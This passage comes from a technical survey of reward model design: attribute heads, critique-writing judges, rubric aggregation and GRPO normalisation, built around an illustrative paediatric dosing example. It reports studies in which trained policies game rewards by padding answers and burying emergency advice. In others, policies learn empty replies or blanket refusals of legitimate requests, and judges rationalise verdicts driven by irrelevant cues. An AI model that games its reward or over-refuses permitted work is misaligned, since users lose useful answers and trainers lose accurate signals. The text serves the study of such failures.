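| 3. Correct it, and explain the correction in one sentence. | The correction may make question 4 unnecessary. | A program can make the correction, as with most spelling mistakes. | "150 mg, because 15 mg × 10 kg = 150 mg." |
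| 4. Is the error small, moderate or large? Use the examples as a guide. | She judges size before thinking about harm. | The error and the correction are both numbers, so a program can compare them. | Skipped: 1,500 ÷ 150 = 10. |
| 5. How likely is a parent to act on it, how likely is harm if they do, and how bad would it be? | She has now identified the error and its size. | The fault is only one of spelling or style, or she has already judged the same fault for similar readers. | 10%, 20%, serious liver injury. |
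| 6. How sure are you that the original is wrong and your correction is right? | She has now examined both. | A reference book settles the matter. | 80% sure that 150 mg is better than 120 mg. |

For answer A, question 6 covers only the correction, because the formulary already rules out 1,500 mg. After question 2, the form can show a model's draft list of other faults, such as a missing daily limit, for her to accept or reject individually. The form stores her first two replies separately, so a trainer can see what she noticed without help.

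If she accepts an answer at question 1, the form asks her to copy out the single dose and the daily limit, which takes a few seconds if the answer is complete. With answer C, she would look for the limit, find it missing, and could then change her verdict.

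## Reward models that keep more than one number

The paediatrician's form for answer A contains a category, a correction, an estimate of harm and a probability. A standard reward model returns one number per answer, so a trainer who wants to keep all four needs a model that outputs more or takes more information as input.

### One score for each attribute

An attribute model reads a prompt and an answer and returns several scores. The HelpSteer datasets supply human ratings for this purpose, on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the model's scores $R(x,y)$ and the list of ratings $\mathbf{r}$:

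$$\lVert R(x,y)-\mathbf{r}\rVert^2$$

Each rating applies to a single answer, so it can record a fault that both answers in a pair share, such as a missing daily limit. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, combined attribute scores using weights that depended on the prompt.

Ratings are scarcer than comparisons, and attribute models often judge less well as a result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, dealt with this by training on both kinds of data at once:

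1. A language model reads the prompt and answer and turns them into a list of features.
2. One output layer, or head, calculates an overall score from the features. It learns from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. A second head calculates attribute scores from the same features. It learns from HelpSteer2 ratings through the squared error.
4. Both losses adjust the features, so the ratings can improve the overall score too.

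The researchers used small reward models to pick the best of up to 405 answers to prompts unlike the training data, and a larger reward model judged the picks. Averaging an overall model with a separately trained attribute model worked worse than using the overall model alone. Training the overall and attribute heads together worked better than both of these methods.

The overall head was about as good by itself as the average of both heads. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem that if attribute ratings tend to rise with overall preference, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. But the guarantee covers only the average, so Answer A could have a respectable average because of its excellent prose, despite the wrong dose. A trainer who uses only the overall head also loses the second head's breakdown.

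Adding heads to a reward model takes little compute or memory. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask good research questions, leaves the language model inside its reward model unchanged and trains a small head for each objective on human annotations. Together the heads need about 300 MB of graphics memory. Each head gives a probability for every possible label, so a head for "dose error" could return "90% yes" instead of a score. However, heads on an unchanged model can only use distinctions that the model's features already contain.

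The arrangement of the heads can also matter. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compared three reward models for a system that handles images and text. The policy trained with a single-head model learned to give the same template refusals to harmful and legitimate requests, and its scores fell far below their starting point. Training attribute heads first and then a final head to combine them helped only slightly, while parallel heads did best. The single head seems to have learned no useful reward, so the advantage of separate heads is probably smaller in most cases than in this comparison.

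### A corrected answer instead of a score

A reward model can also write out a preferred answer. Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained one on ordinary preference pairs in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (AAAI 2025). The model learns to turn the rejected answer in each pair into the preferred one, and to copy the preferred answer unchanged.

Reinforcement learning still needs numbers, so the method compares the policy's answer with the reward model's version. Each token gets +1 until the two differ. From then on, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written a different token there and 0 otherwise.

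Suppose the policy writes "Give 1,500 mg now", the reward model writes "Give 150 mg now", and each dose is one token. "Give" gets +1, "1,500" gets −1, and "mg" and "now" get 0. If the policy had written "160" instead, that token would also get −1. The reward model's text contains the right dose, but converting it to token scores discards the size of the error and the correction. A trainer could avoid this by keeping the text and using it as an edit or a critique.

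If B is preferred to A, the model learns both to correct the dose and to add spelling mistakes. Pairs of original and edited answers are therefore safer here too.

In a safety test with a 2-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO taught the policy to refuse too much, and its average helpfulness score fell from −3.45 to −9.57. With the new token scores, it fell only to −4.14. GPT-4 judged the policy trained with token scores safer than the starting model 88% of the time, compared with 59% for the policy trained with ordinary PPO.

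Some of the benefit remained when Zhou and colleagues added up the token scores and gave the policy a single number. The policy trained this way still beat ordinary PPO in 67% to 79% of comparisons. Learning to write corrections therefore seems to have made the reward model a better judge overall. The paper's error ranges don't show how precise these percentages are, because nearly all of the ranges equal $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single comparison with win rate $p$.

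Without the +1s, two policies learned to give empty answers in 68.5% and 86% of cases, because an empty answer has no tokens to penalize.

### Critiques before verdicts

Generative reward models write out their reasons before they judge. DeepSeek-GRM (2025) writes principles for judging the question and then a critique of the answers, and RM-R1 (2025) reasons in text before choosing an answer. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training for such models has relied largely on whether the final verdict matches the preference label. With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces whatever critique came before it.

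Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often language models reach the right verdict for the reasons people gave. They split human critiques from *HelpSteer3* into separate points and asked each model for its five main reasons. Another model matched these reasons with the human points, counting each reason at most once.

In one example, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that people preferred. o3 cited the other answer's failure to keep to the limit or include the product's name, and it matched three of the four points people made. o3-mini cited emoji and clear labels as strengths, and matched none of the four.

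Even the best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points. The models' other reasons may still be valid, because people don't write down every valid reason. A model limited to five reasons also can't match all of a seven-point critique. But these limits don't easily explain the difference between o3 and o3-mini, since both models faced them.

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons match human reasons less closely. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the model's reasons, which is higher when the matching reasons come earlier in its list. Suppose the paediatrician gives two reasons for rejecting answer A, and the model's list contains one of them, the tenfold overdose. The score is 0.5 if the overdose is first on the list and 0.25 if it comes second, after a remark about tone. With this reward, the match with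 human reasons was 37%, compared with 25% for verdict-only training. Accuracy was also 3 points higher on one benchmark and 7 points higher on another.

Human critiques are expensive, so Li and colleagues used 12,000 of them alongside 48,000 pairs that had only a preference label. During training, a second model lists the points that a good critique should cover. A checker then marks each point in the reward model's critique as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$ points match, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, the critique's score is

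$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

$q$ is 0.8 with two matches and one missing point, but 0.67 with two matches and one incorrect point, so misstating a dose lowers the score more than omitting it. The score counts only when the verdict is right. If every attempt gets the verdict wrong, the reward model revises one critique using the list of points, without being given the answer people preferred.

This method improved on the other training methods across seven benchmarks, with models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. It is promising for a trainer with one paediatrician, because her few hundred or thousand critiques could guide training on many plain labels. But the second model might not list the right points for a drug that none of her critiques covered.

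Another approach, *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trains the reward model to list the differences between two answers and label each one material or immaterial. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion and picks a winner. Differences in facts, reasoning or how well the answers follow instructions are material. Differences in length and formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for a particular length or format. The difference in dose between A and B would be material. But 165 mg in place of 150 mg might well be material too, and the two labels can't show that 1,500 mg is much worse.

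### Does the critique decide the verdict?

A good critique is useful for training only if the verdict depends on it. Kumar (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested language-model judges on a dataset of 1,000 summaries by changing irrelevant cues, such as labels, but not the texts. Both the verdicts and the explanations tended to follow the cues. A judge can therefore reach a verdict for a bad reason and then write a plausible defence of it.

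Rewarding a model for matching people's reasons reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out, because the model could learn to write those reasons while choosing on some other basis. *Judging the Justification* (2026) trains judges on pairs of critiques that reach the same correct verdict, but one supports it better. After training, the judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, and their scores on a measure of consistent accuracy rose by up to 14.8 points.

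A trainer can test whether the critique affects the verdict by editing it. If the reward model has written "the dose is ten times too high", the trainer changes this to "the dose is correct" and lets the model finish its verdict. If the model still rejects answer A as firmly as before, that sentence had little effect. A changed verdict is weaker evidence that the critique matters, because a model may follow an inserted sentence without normally relying on the ones it writes.

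### Scoring against a written policy

A reward model's input can also include information about who will read an answer. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built a model that takes a conversation, its final answer and a written list of safety rules, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" and a reward between 0 and 1. Answer B would break a rule against all dosing advice but satisfy one that allows doses from a formulary, so its score should change when the rule does.

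To teach the model how strict a rule is, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. A language model lists kinds of violation within a category, such as violence, and ranks them by severity.
2. It writes several versions of the rule. The most lenient bans only the worst violations, and stricter ones ban milder violations too.
3. A classifier applies two versions to the same conversations. The researchers keep the pair if they are statistically confident that more than 95% of answers that break the lenient version also break the strict one.
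4. The reward model learns to score an answer higher under the lenient version than under the strict one.

The third step requires at least 59 answers that break the lenient rule, even if the classifier finds no exceptions. People checked 100 of the pairs that passed and agreed with the intended order in 85 of them.

The table shows how often the model identified the safer member of a pair, where guessing would give 50%.

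| Test | What differs within the pair | Configurable model | Best of three other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails-Aug | The rule | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| WildGuardMix-Aug | The rule | 64.8% | 59.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | The answer | 76.3% | 64.2% |

The first two tests are about severity, but they mostly measure whether the same answer gets a lower score under a stricter rule. Jiang and colleagues made the pairs for those tests the same way they made the training data. The third test compares different answers but checks only which one is safer. A model could do well on all three and still give doses of 300 mg and 1,500 mg the same score.

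Training also makes the same reward represent both the probability that the answer is safe and how bad a violation is.

Still, this design makes it easy to change the rules without collecting new labels. A hospital could state that nurses will check every dose, and an app for parents could state that nobody will. The trainer would have to test whether the model adjusts its scores sensibly, because the model was trained on rules about categories of unsafe content, not the chance that someone acts on a wrong dose.

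### What each design can keep

In this table, "explicit" means the output has a place for the information and the model can learn it from suitable labels. "Implicit" means the information may influence the output, but nobody can reliably read it from the output. "No" means the output has no place for it. The second and third rows are the ordinal and Gaussian models from earlier sections.

| Output | Category | Magnitude | Direction of fix | Stakes | Confidence |
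| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One overall score | No | Implicit | No | Implicit | Implicit |
| Grade for the gap between answers | No | Explicit, but only as a gap | No | Implicit | Implicit |
| Mean and spread | No | Implicit | No | Implicit | Explicit |
| One score per attribute | Explicit | Explicit, if experts rate it | No | Explicit, if experts rate it | Implicit |
| Corrected answer | Implicit | Implicit | Explicit | No | Implicit |
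| Critique and verdict | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit |
| Score under a written policy | Implicit | Implicit | No | Implicit | Explicit |

A critique could state all five kinds of information, but most training methods don't require it to. The size of the error and the likely harm would become explicit if the paediatrician's critiques always gave them and training rewarded the model for matching them. Attribute heads can cover everything except the fix if one of them predicts confidence, so adding a written correction would cover all five.

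### A test with three doses

A trainer can test whether a reward model has learned a distinction by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the score changes as experts say it should. To test magnitude, we can change only the dose in answer A, to 160, 300 or 1,500 mg, and compare each score with that of a 150 mg version. The scores below are invented.

| Dose | Compared with 150 mg | Paediatrician's grade | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
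| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 mg | Correct | No error | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 160 mg | 7% too high | Small | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 300 mg | Twice as high | Moderate | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 1,500 mg | Ten times as high | Large | −3.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Model 1's scores follow the paediatrician's grades. Model 2 scores the correct dose above the wrong ones but scores all wrong doses alike, and model 3's scores hardly change with the dose. A test that only paired the correct dose with each wrong one would give models 1 and 2 full marks. Comparing the wrong doses with one another reveals the difference between them.

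The trainer also needs to know how much scores change for irrelevant reasons. *DynaCF* (2026) measures this by changing an answer's formatting, length or tone without changing its meaning, and recording how much its lead over the other answer shifts. If such edits typically move a score by 0.3, all of model 3's differences could be noise.

The 1,500 mg answer is both more wrong and more dangerous, so this test doesn't separate magnitude from stakes. To test stakes, the trainer keeps the answers the same and changes the question, for example from a parent's request to a line of dialogue for a novel. Because scores for different prompts may be on different scales, the trainer should compare the dose error with the same minor fault in each setting.

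Suppose correcting the dose raises the score by 7 for the parent and by 1 for the novel, while correcting a misspelling raises it by 0.5 in both cases. The ratio of the two gains is 14 for the parent and 2 for the novel, so the model has learned that the dose matters less in fiction. If the ratio is 14 in both cases, the model has probably learned only that the dose is wrong.

To compare categories of error, the paediatrician first needs two different kinds of error that she considers equally large and harmful. She might decide that leaving out the daily limit is about as bad as stating it as 700 mg instead of 600 mg. A model with one overall score should then rate the two answers about equally. An attribute model should lower the completeness score for the omission and the accuracy score for the wrong limit.

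Errors that models make naturally are less suitable for these tests. Wang found that 71% of the low-severity errors in the ERRORQUAKE data were retrieval failures, while 39% of the high-severity ones were fabrications. A reward model that merely penalised invented facts might therefore appear to measure severity.

Experts should see the same context as the reward model. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people judged errors about colour and type more severely when they also had visual context.

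### When the rewriting changes too much

A program can replace one dose with another, but changing an answer's tone usually requires a language model, which may alter other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change they requested. If it rewrote answer B in a more reassuring tone, a higher score might be due to the corrected typos rather than the tone.

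Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice. The first rewrite makes B reassuring and the second makes it blunt again. Both versions now have correct spelling, so the trainer compares them with each other and ignores the original:

$$\delta = R(\text{reassuring rewrite}) - R(\text{blunt rewrite of that rewrite})$$

The average of $\delta$ over many answers estimates the effect of a reassuring tone. This works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they add the same amount to the reward in both versions. The second condition could fail for medical answers. For example, if better spelling made a reward model penalize a wrong dose less, the effect of spelling would depend on the dose.

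The same kind of rewrite can supply training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to worsen one important attribute of an answer while changing as little else as possible. A trainer who does this should hold some types of error back for testing, or the test may only show that the reward model recognizes the types it was trained on.

### What the benchmarks measure

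The pairs in RewardBench cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench also uses right and wrong answers but tests whether writing style misleads the model. Chen and colleagues compared ArmoRM, the older attribute model, with their own 8-billion-parameter generative model. ArmoRM scored higher on RewardBench (90.4% against 86.1%) but lower on RM-Bench (67.7% against 76.1%). Neither result shows whether a model would score 300 mg above 1,500 mg.

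Some benchmarks come closer. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) reports judges' accuracy separately for five ways of introducing an error into a mathematical proof. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78% of the time on one kind and 52% on another, which used minimal changes to the proof. One smaller judge ranged from 94% to 20%. The benchmark has 250 pairs, or about 50 of each kind if they are evenly divided, so each figure could be off by as much as 14 points, but the largest differences are far too big to be chance. This tests accuracy by category of error, but not necessarily by size, because a small change to a proof isn't always a small error.

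*From Scores to Preferences* (2025) sorts pairs of speech recordings by the difference in their human quality ratings. Every reward model made most of its mistakes on the closest pairs, where even the best conventional model was wrong at least 40% of the time. This shows how accuracy depends on the size of the rating difference, but not whether the gap between a model's scores grows in proportion to it. The recordings in each pair also differ in many ways at once.

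None of these benchmarks changes only the size of the error in an answer, or only the situation in which someone will use the answer. A trainer and a paediatrician could build a small test of this kind in an afternoon, since four versions of one answer, each with a different dose, give six pairs to compare.

### When separate scores move together

A reward model can have five outputs that all reflect one overall judgement. In human rating, this is called the halo effect, where a good overall impression raises every mark. Answer A's fluent prose might raise its accuracy score, and the separate outputs would then add little.

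Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese essays on five skills and looked for links between the marks that essay quality couldn't explain. Marks that a model gave in a single reply reflected a common impression, and asking for each mark separately halved the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its language models judge one criterion at a time in its main runs, to avoid this halo effect.

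A fairer comparison found no credible difference in halo between the essay models and trained human markers, although the first had suggested that the models had at least as much. The problem may therefore begin with the experts' own ratings. If marks for accuracy and style always rise together in the training data, a reward model gets little signal for separating them, however many heads it has.

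The three-dose test can detect this too. If changing 150 mg to 1,500 mg lowers the scores for spelling and coherence as much as the score for accuracy, the heads are no longer scoring separate qualities. The most useful training examples for keeping the scores separate are answers that are good in one respect and bad in another, such as A and B.

### The cost of written judgements

An attribute model reads an answer once and returns all its scores. A generative model also has to write its critique token by token. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens per judgement in training. At that limit, comparing every pair among eight sampled answers to a question takes 28 judgements and up to about 115,000 tokens. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference takes eight judgements and up to about 33,000 tokens, which is still a lot of computation when training covers thousands of questions.

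Fixing the halo effect by judging five criteria separately takes five replies instead of one. Averaging repeated judgements takes even more replies and may not help much. In Sunkavalli's study, averaging made a model's marks more consistent but not more accurate, and two models that agreed equally well with human markers could still differ by as much as 219 points out of 1,000. Comparing a model's marks with human marks on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that could be removed. An hour of the paediatrician grading reference answers may help a trainer more than thousands of extra critiques.

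Writing a critique of every answer also seems wasteful. Attribute heads could score all the answers, and the generative model could critique only those with a possible dose error, high stakes or an uncertain score. It should also critique a random sample of the rest, because the heads may fail to detect an error such as the 1,500 mg dose.

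## How combining and scaling rewards can erase the distinctions

Combining and rescaling scores can give a tenfold overdose the same effect on the policy as a misspelled word, even if the reward model scores the dose, the daily limit and the spelling separately and gets all three right. Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so the trainer has to choose an aggregation rule to combine the scores into a reward. GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group to get advantages.

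### Adding up a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a language model judges the answer on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets, much like a HealthBench score. In implicit aggregation, the model reads the whole rubric, including labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

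Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle, and implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model. One possible reason for the brittleness is that they weight an essential criterion at 1 and an optional one at 0.3, so an answer that gets the dose wrong but meets four optional criteria would outscore one that only gets the dose right.

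After the trainer adds up the scores, the optimizer has no record of which criteria produced the total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO gives two answers in a group the same advantage whenever their weighted totals are equal. The paediatrician's rubric gave 10 points for the right dose, 7 for the daily limit and 3 for clean writing. An answer with only the right dose would tie at 10 points with a well-written answer that states the limit but gives no dose.

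### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what a policy learns from a weighted sum. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GRPO, using a judge model to check each criterion. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

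| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the paper's own method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. A developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the training had worked.

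After training, the policy wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer. In another case, it first advised calling 911 after 2,165 characters.

To find out what raised the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed.

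| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase also changed the reward by about 1 point, so the smallest changes here may be noise. Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, mention one more item from the checklist and still score about 6 points higher.

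Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. Changing the criterion weights left it at 25.3. The dataset doesn't explain the fall either, because a model that imitated example answers from the same dataset scored 66.3. A stronger penalty for drifting from the untrained model restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to that model.

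### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$s_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the group's total weight, ignoring minus signs. Each group also has a failure clause, which specifies a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training, and the judge then gives one verdict per group.

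This makes easy points worth much less on their own. Suppose a group has three criteria and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time each, independently. Meeting the third then earns the group's full weight 81% of the time. If it meets those two only 10% of the time each, meeting the third earns anything only 1% of the time.

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and it had the highest coverage. With the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, ProRubric scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum and 54.1 before training. ProRubric still adds rewards across groups, so the policy still gets a higher reward for writing more. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

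The strict rule may not be what helped. Giving the whole original checklist a single score worked about as well, consistent with what Gunjal and colleagues found. Allowing partial credit within each group also worked about as well, with an appropriateness of 36.3. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness to 34.5, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. In all these versions, no criterion earns a fixed reward by itself.

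The effect of the weighted sum also depends on the subject. On smaller sets of prompts, it lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten criteria recovered 7.5.

Language models, not clinicians, produced all these scores. Two judges from different companies compared answers without seeing any rubric. Both preferred the untrained medical model to the one trained on the weighted sum, in 66% and 94% of pairs, which makes the main finding more believable. The judges disagreed about whether ProRubric's policy was better than the untrained model, so it's unclear whether patients would be better off with it.

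Grouping can also erase a distinction that the sum preserved. Suppose the paediatrician's three dosing criteria form one group: 10 points for the right dose, 7 for the daily limit and −10 for a dangerous dose. The group weighs 27, and clean writing weighs 3. If answer B states the limit, it scores 27/30, or 0.9. Answers A and C both fail the dosing group, so each scores 0.1, and the tenfold overdose in A gets the same score as the missing sentence in C. Putting the dangerous dose in its own group would separate them again, with A at 0.1 and C at 0.43.

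### Credit for missing content

No aggregation rule can make up for wrong verdicts on the criteria. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that judges had marked as meeting a criterion. They had a language model delete everything the criterion required, then had the judges grade the edited answers. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but probably not enough of them to explain such high rates.

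One mistake of this kind can reverse an update. Under the paediatrician's weighted sum, B scores 0.85 and C scores 0.65. If the group contains only these two, the average is 0.75, so C's advantage before rescaling is −0.10. If C says "don't give too much" and the judge wrongly counts that as stating the daily limit, C's score rises to 1.0 and the average to 0.925. C's advantage becomes +0.075 and B's becomes −0.075, so the policy learns to leave the limit out.

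Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion and keep only the lowest:

$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{satisfied}},\ u_{\text{present}},\ u_{\text{supported}})$$

The scores cover whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information, and whether the evidence supports it. Under the minimum rule, a high satisfaction score can't earn credit if the judge detects that the limit is missing. The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 points over GRPO with a fixed judge. The minimum rule accounts for only part of that gain, because the method also revises the rubric during training and tests whether a second model can find key facts in the answer.

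### Weights, conditions and limits

Fan and Yoon also adjust the weights during training. They give more weight to the types of criteria that the policy often fails, but a "nice-to-have" can never outweigh a comparable "must-have", and contraindications always keep the highest weight. This preserves the order of individual criteria, but several optional ones can still add up to more than an essential one. The adjustments also depend on how often the policy fails, which may have little to do with how much harm a failure does.

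In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) derive the weights of criteria from comparisons between them. A language model compares two criteria at a time, in both orders, and picks the one that matters more for the question. Each clear preference becomes a fixed ratio between two weights, and the method finds the set of weights that best fits all the ratios. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model re-evaluates them.

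If the dose ranks above the limit and the limit above spelling, a ratio of 3 gives them weights of about 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. The dose then counts about four times as much as spelling, whereas in the earlier estimate the expected harm from A's dose was 2,000 times that from B's spelling. The comparisons determine only the order of the weights, and the chosen ratio largely determines how far apart they are. Yang and colleagues report that their weights predict preferences better than equal weights do and lead to better policies. A paediatrician could make the comparisons herself, since four criteria need only six comparisons.

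A trainer can also make one reward depend on another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, and cutting the weight on length to three-quarters or a half had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. So they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their own training method, this raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. For the parent's question, a trainer could give credit for good prose only when the dose is right.

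An older approach puts a limit on harm. Safe RLHF, from 2023, used one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and trained the policy to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $R$ is helpfulness, $C$ is the cost in harm and $d$ is the limit. While average harm is above the limit, training keeps raising the penalty on it, so nobody has to guess in advance how much helpfulness should offset a given harm. But a limit on the average can still allow a rare disaster if the other answers are harmless enough.

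### Dividing by the spread

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, or spread. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question about a dose and four to a request for a short note. Each group has one bad answer, with a penalty of 100 for the wrong dose and 1 for the misspelled note.

| | Dose question | Note |
| --- | --- | --- |
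| Rewards | −100, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | −25 | −0.25 |
| Spread | 43.3 | 0.433 |
| Advantage of the bad answer, with division | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Advantage of each good answer, with division | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Advantage of the bad answer, without division | −75 | −0.75 |
| Advantage of each good answer, without division | 25 | 0.25 |

The division cancels any factor that multiplies a whole group's rewards, so it removes the paediatrician's estimate that one error is 100 times as bad as the other. Some software calculates the spread slightly differently and gets −1.5 and 0.5, but the values are still the same for both prompts.

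*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A carefully graded reward then gives the policy no more information than a binary label would.

Differences in size within a group survive better, but a very bad answer can obscure the difference between a slightly bad answer and a good one. If the rewards are −100 for a wrong dose, −1 for a spelling mistake and 0 for two good answers, the advantages are −1.73, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.59. Training then reinforces the answer with the spelling mistake almost as strongly as the good ones.

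The division can also turn a trivial difference into a strong signal. Suppose all four answers recommend 1,500 mg and one also has a spelling mistake, so the rewards are −100, −100, −100 and −101. The misspelled answer gets −1.73 and the others get 0.58. Training then encourages three answers that recommend a poisonous dose as strongly as it encouraged the good ones in the table. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem in reasoning tasks, where minor rewards such as length dominate the advantage when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

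### Why trainers divide anyway

One reason to divide is that a reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts does not reliably score different prompts on the same scale, so the difference between a gap of 100 on one prompt and a gap of 1 on another may be an accident. Dividing also stops a single prompt from dominating the update.

The division can help with hard questions too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analysed rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the spread is

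$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The size of the update is provably proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, when GRPO divides by $\sigma$, and to $\sigma^2$ when it doesn't. With one right answer out of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33, and with four it is 0.5. The update for the harder question is therefore 66% as large as the update for the evenly split one with the division, but only 44% as large without it. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved performance on the hardest ones, while the version without the division stalled on them.

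Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the spread helps because it adjusts the step size automatically. In their analysis, when the spread is small, the policy's success rate responds smoothly to small changes in its parameters, so a larger step is safe. The division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, but they found no statistically significant difference with a 7-billion-parameter model.

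Both analyses assume right-or-wrong rewards, where the spread depends only on how often the policy is right. If the reward also reflects stakes, the spread may be large because a wrong answer could injure a child, and dividing by the spread shrinks that update too.

### What happened when researchers removed it

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the division a bias because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), omits this division and also stops dividing each answer's update by the answer's length. Dividing by length gives each token in a wrong 400-token answer half the penalty it would get in a 200-token one, so the policy can reduce the penalty on each token by writing longer answers.

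In the paper's experiments, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter, probably because it stopped normalizing by length. But the researchers also stopped dividing by the spread of rewards at the same time, so the result can't show what that second change did by itself.

Even without the division, the size of an update doesn't depend only on stakes. *DisCO* (2025) shows that Dr. GRPO still weights each question by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of getting it right. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose 1% of the time and misspells a note 50% of the time, and the errors cost 100 and 1 as before. Other things being equal, the pressure to correct each one is

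$$100 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

so the dose gets about four times as much. With GRPO's division and large groups, the figures would be $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.10$ and $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$, and the dose would get a fifth as much. Removing the division puts the dose first in this example. If the dangerous dose appeared only once in 10,000 answers, though, the spelling would get more attention either way.

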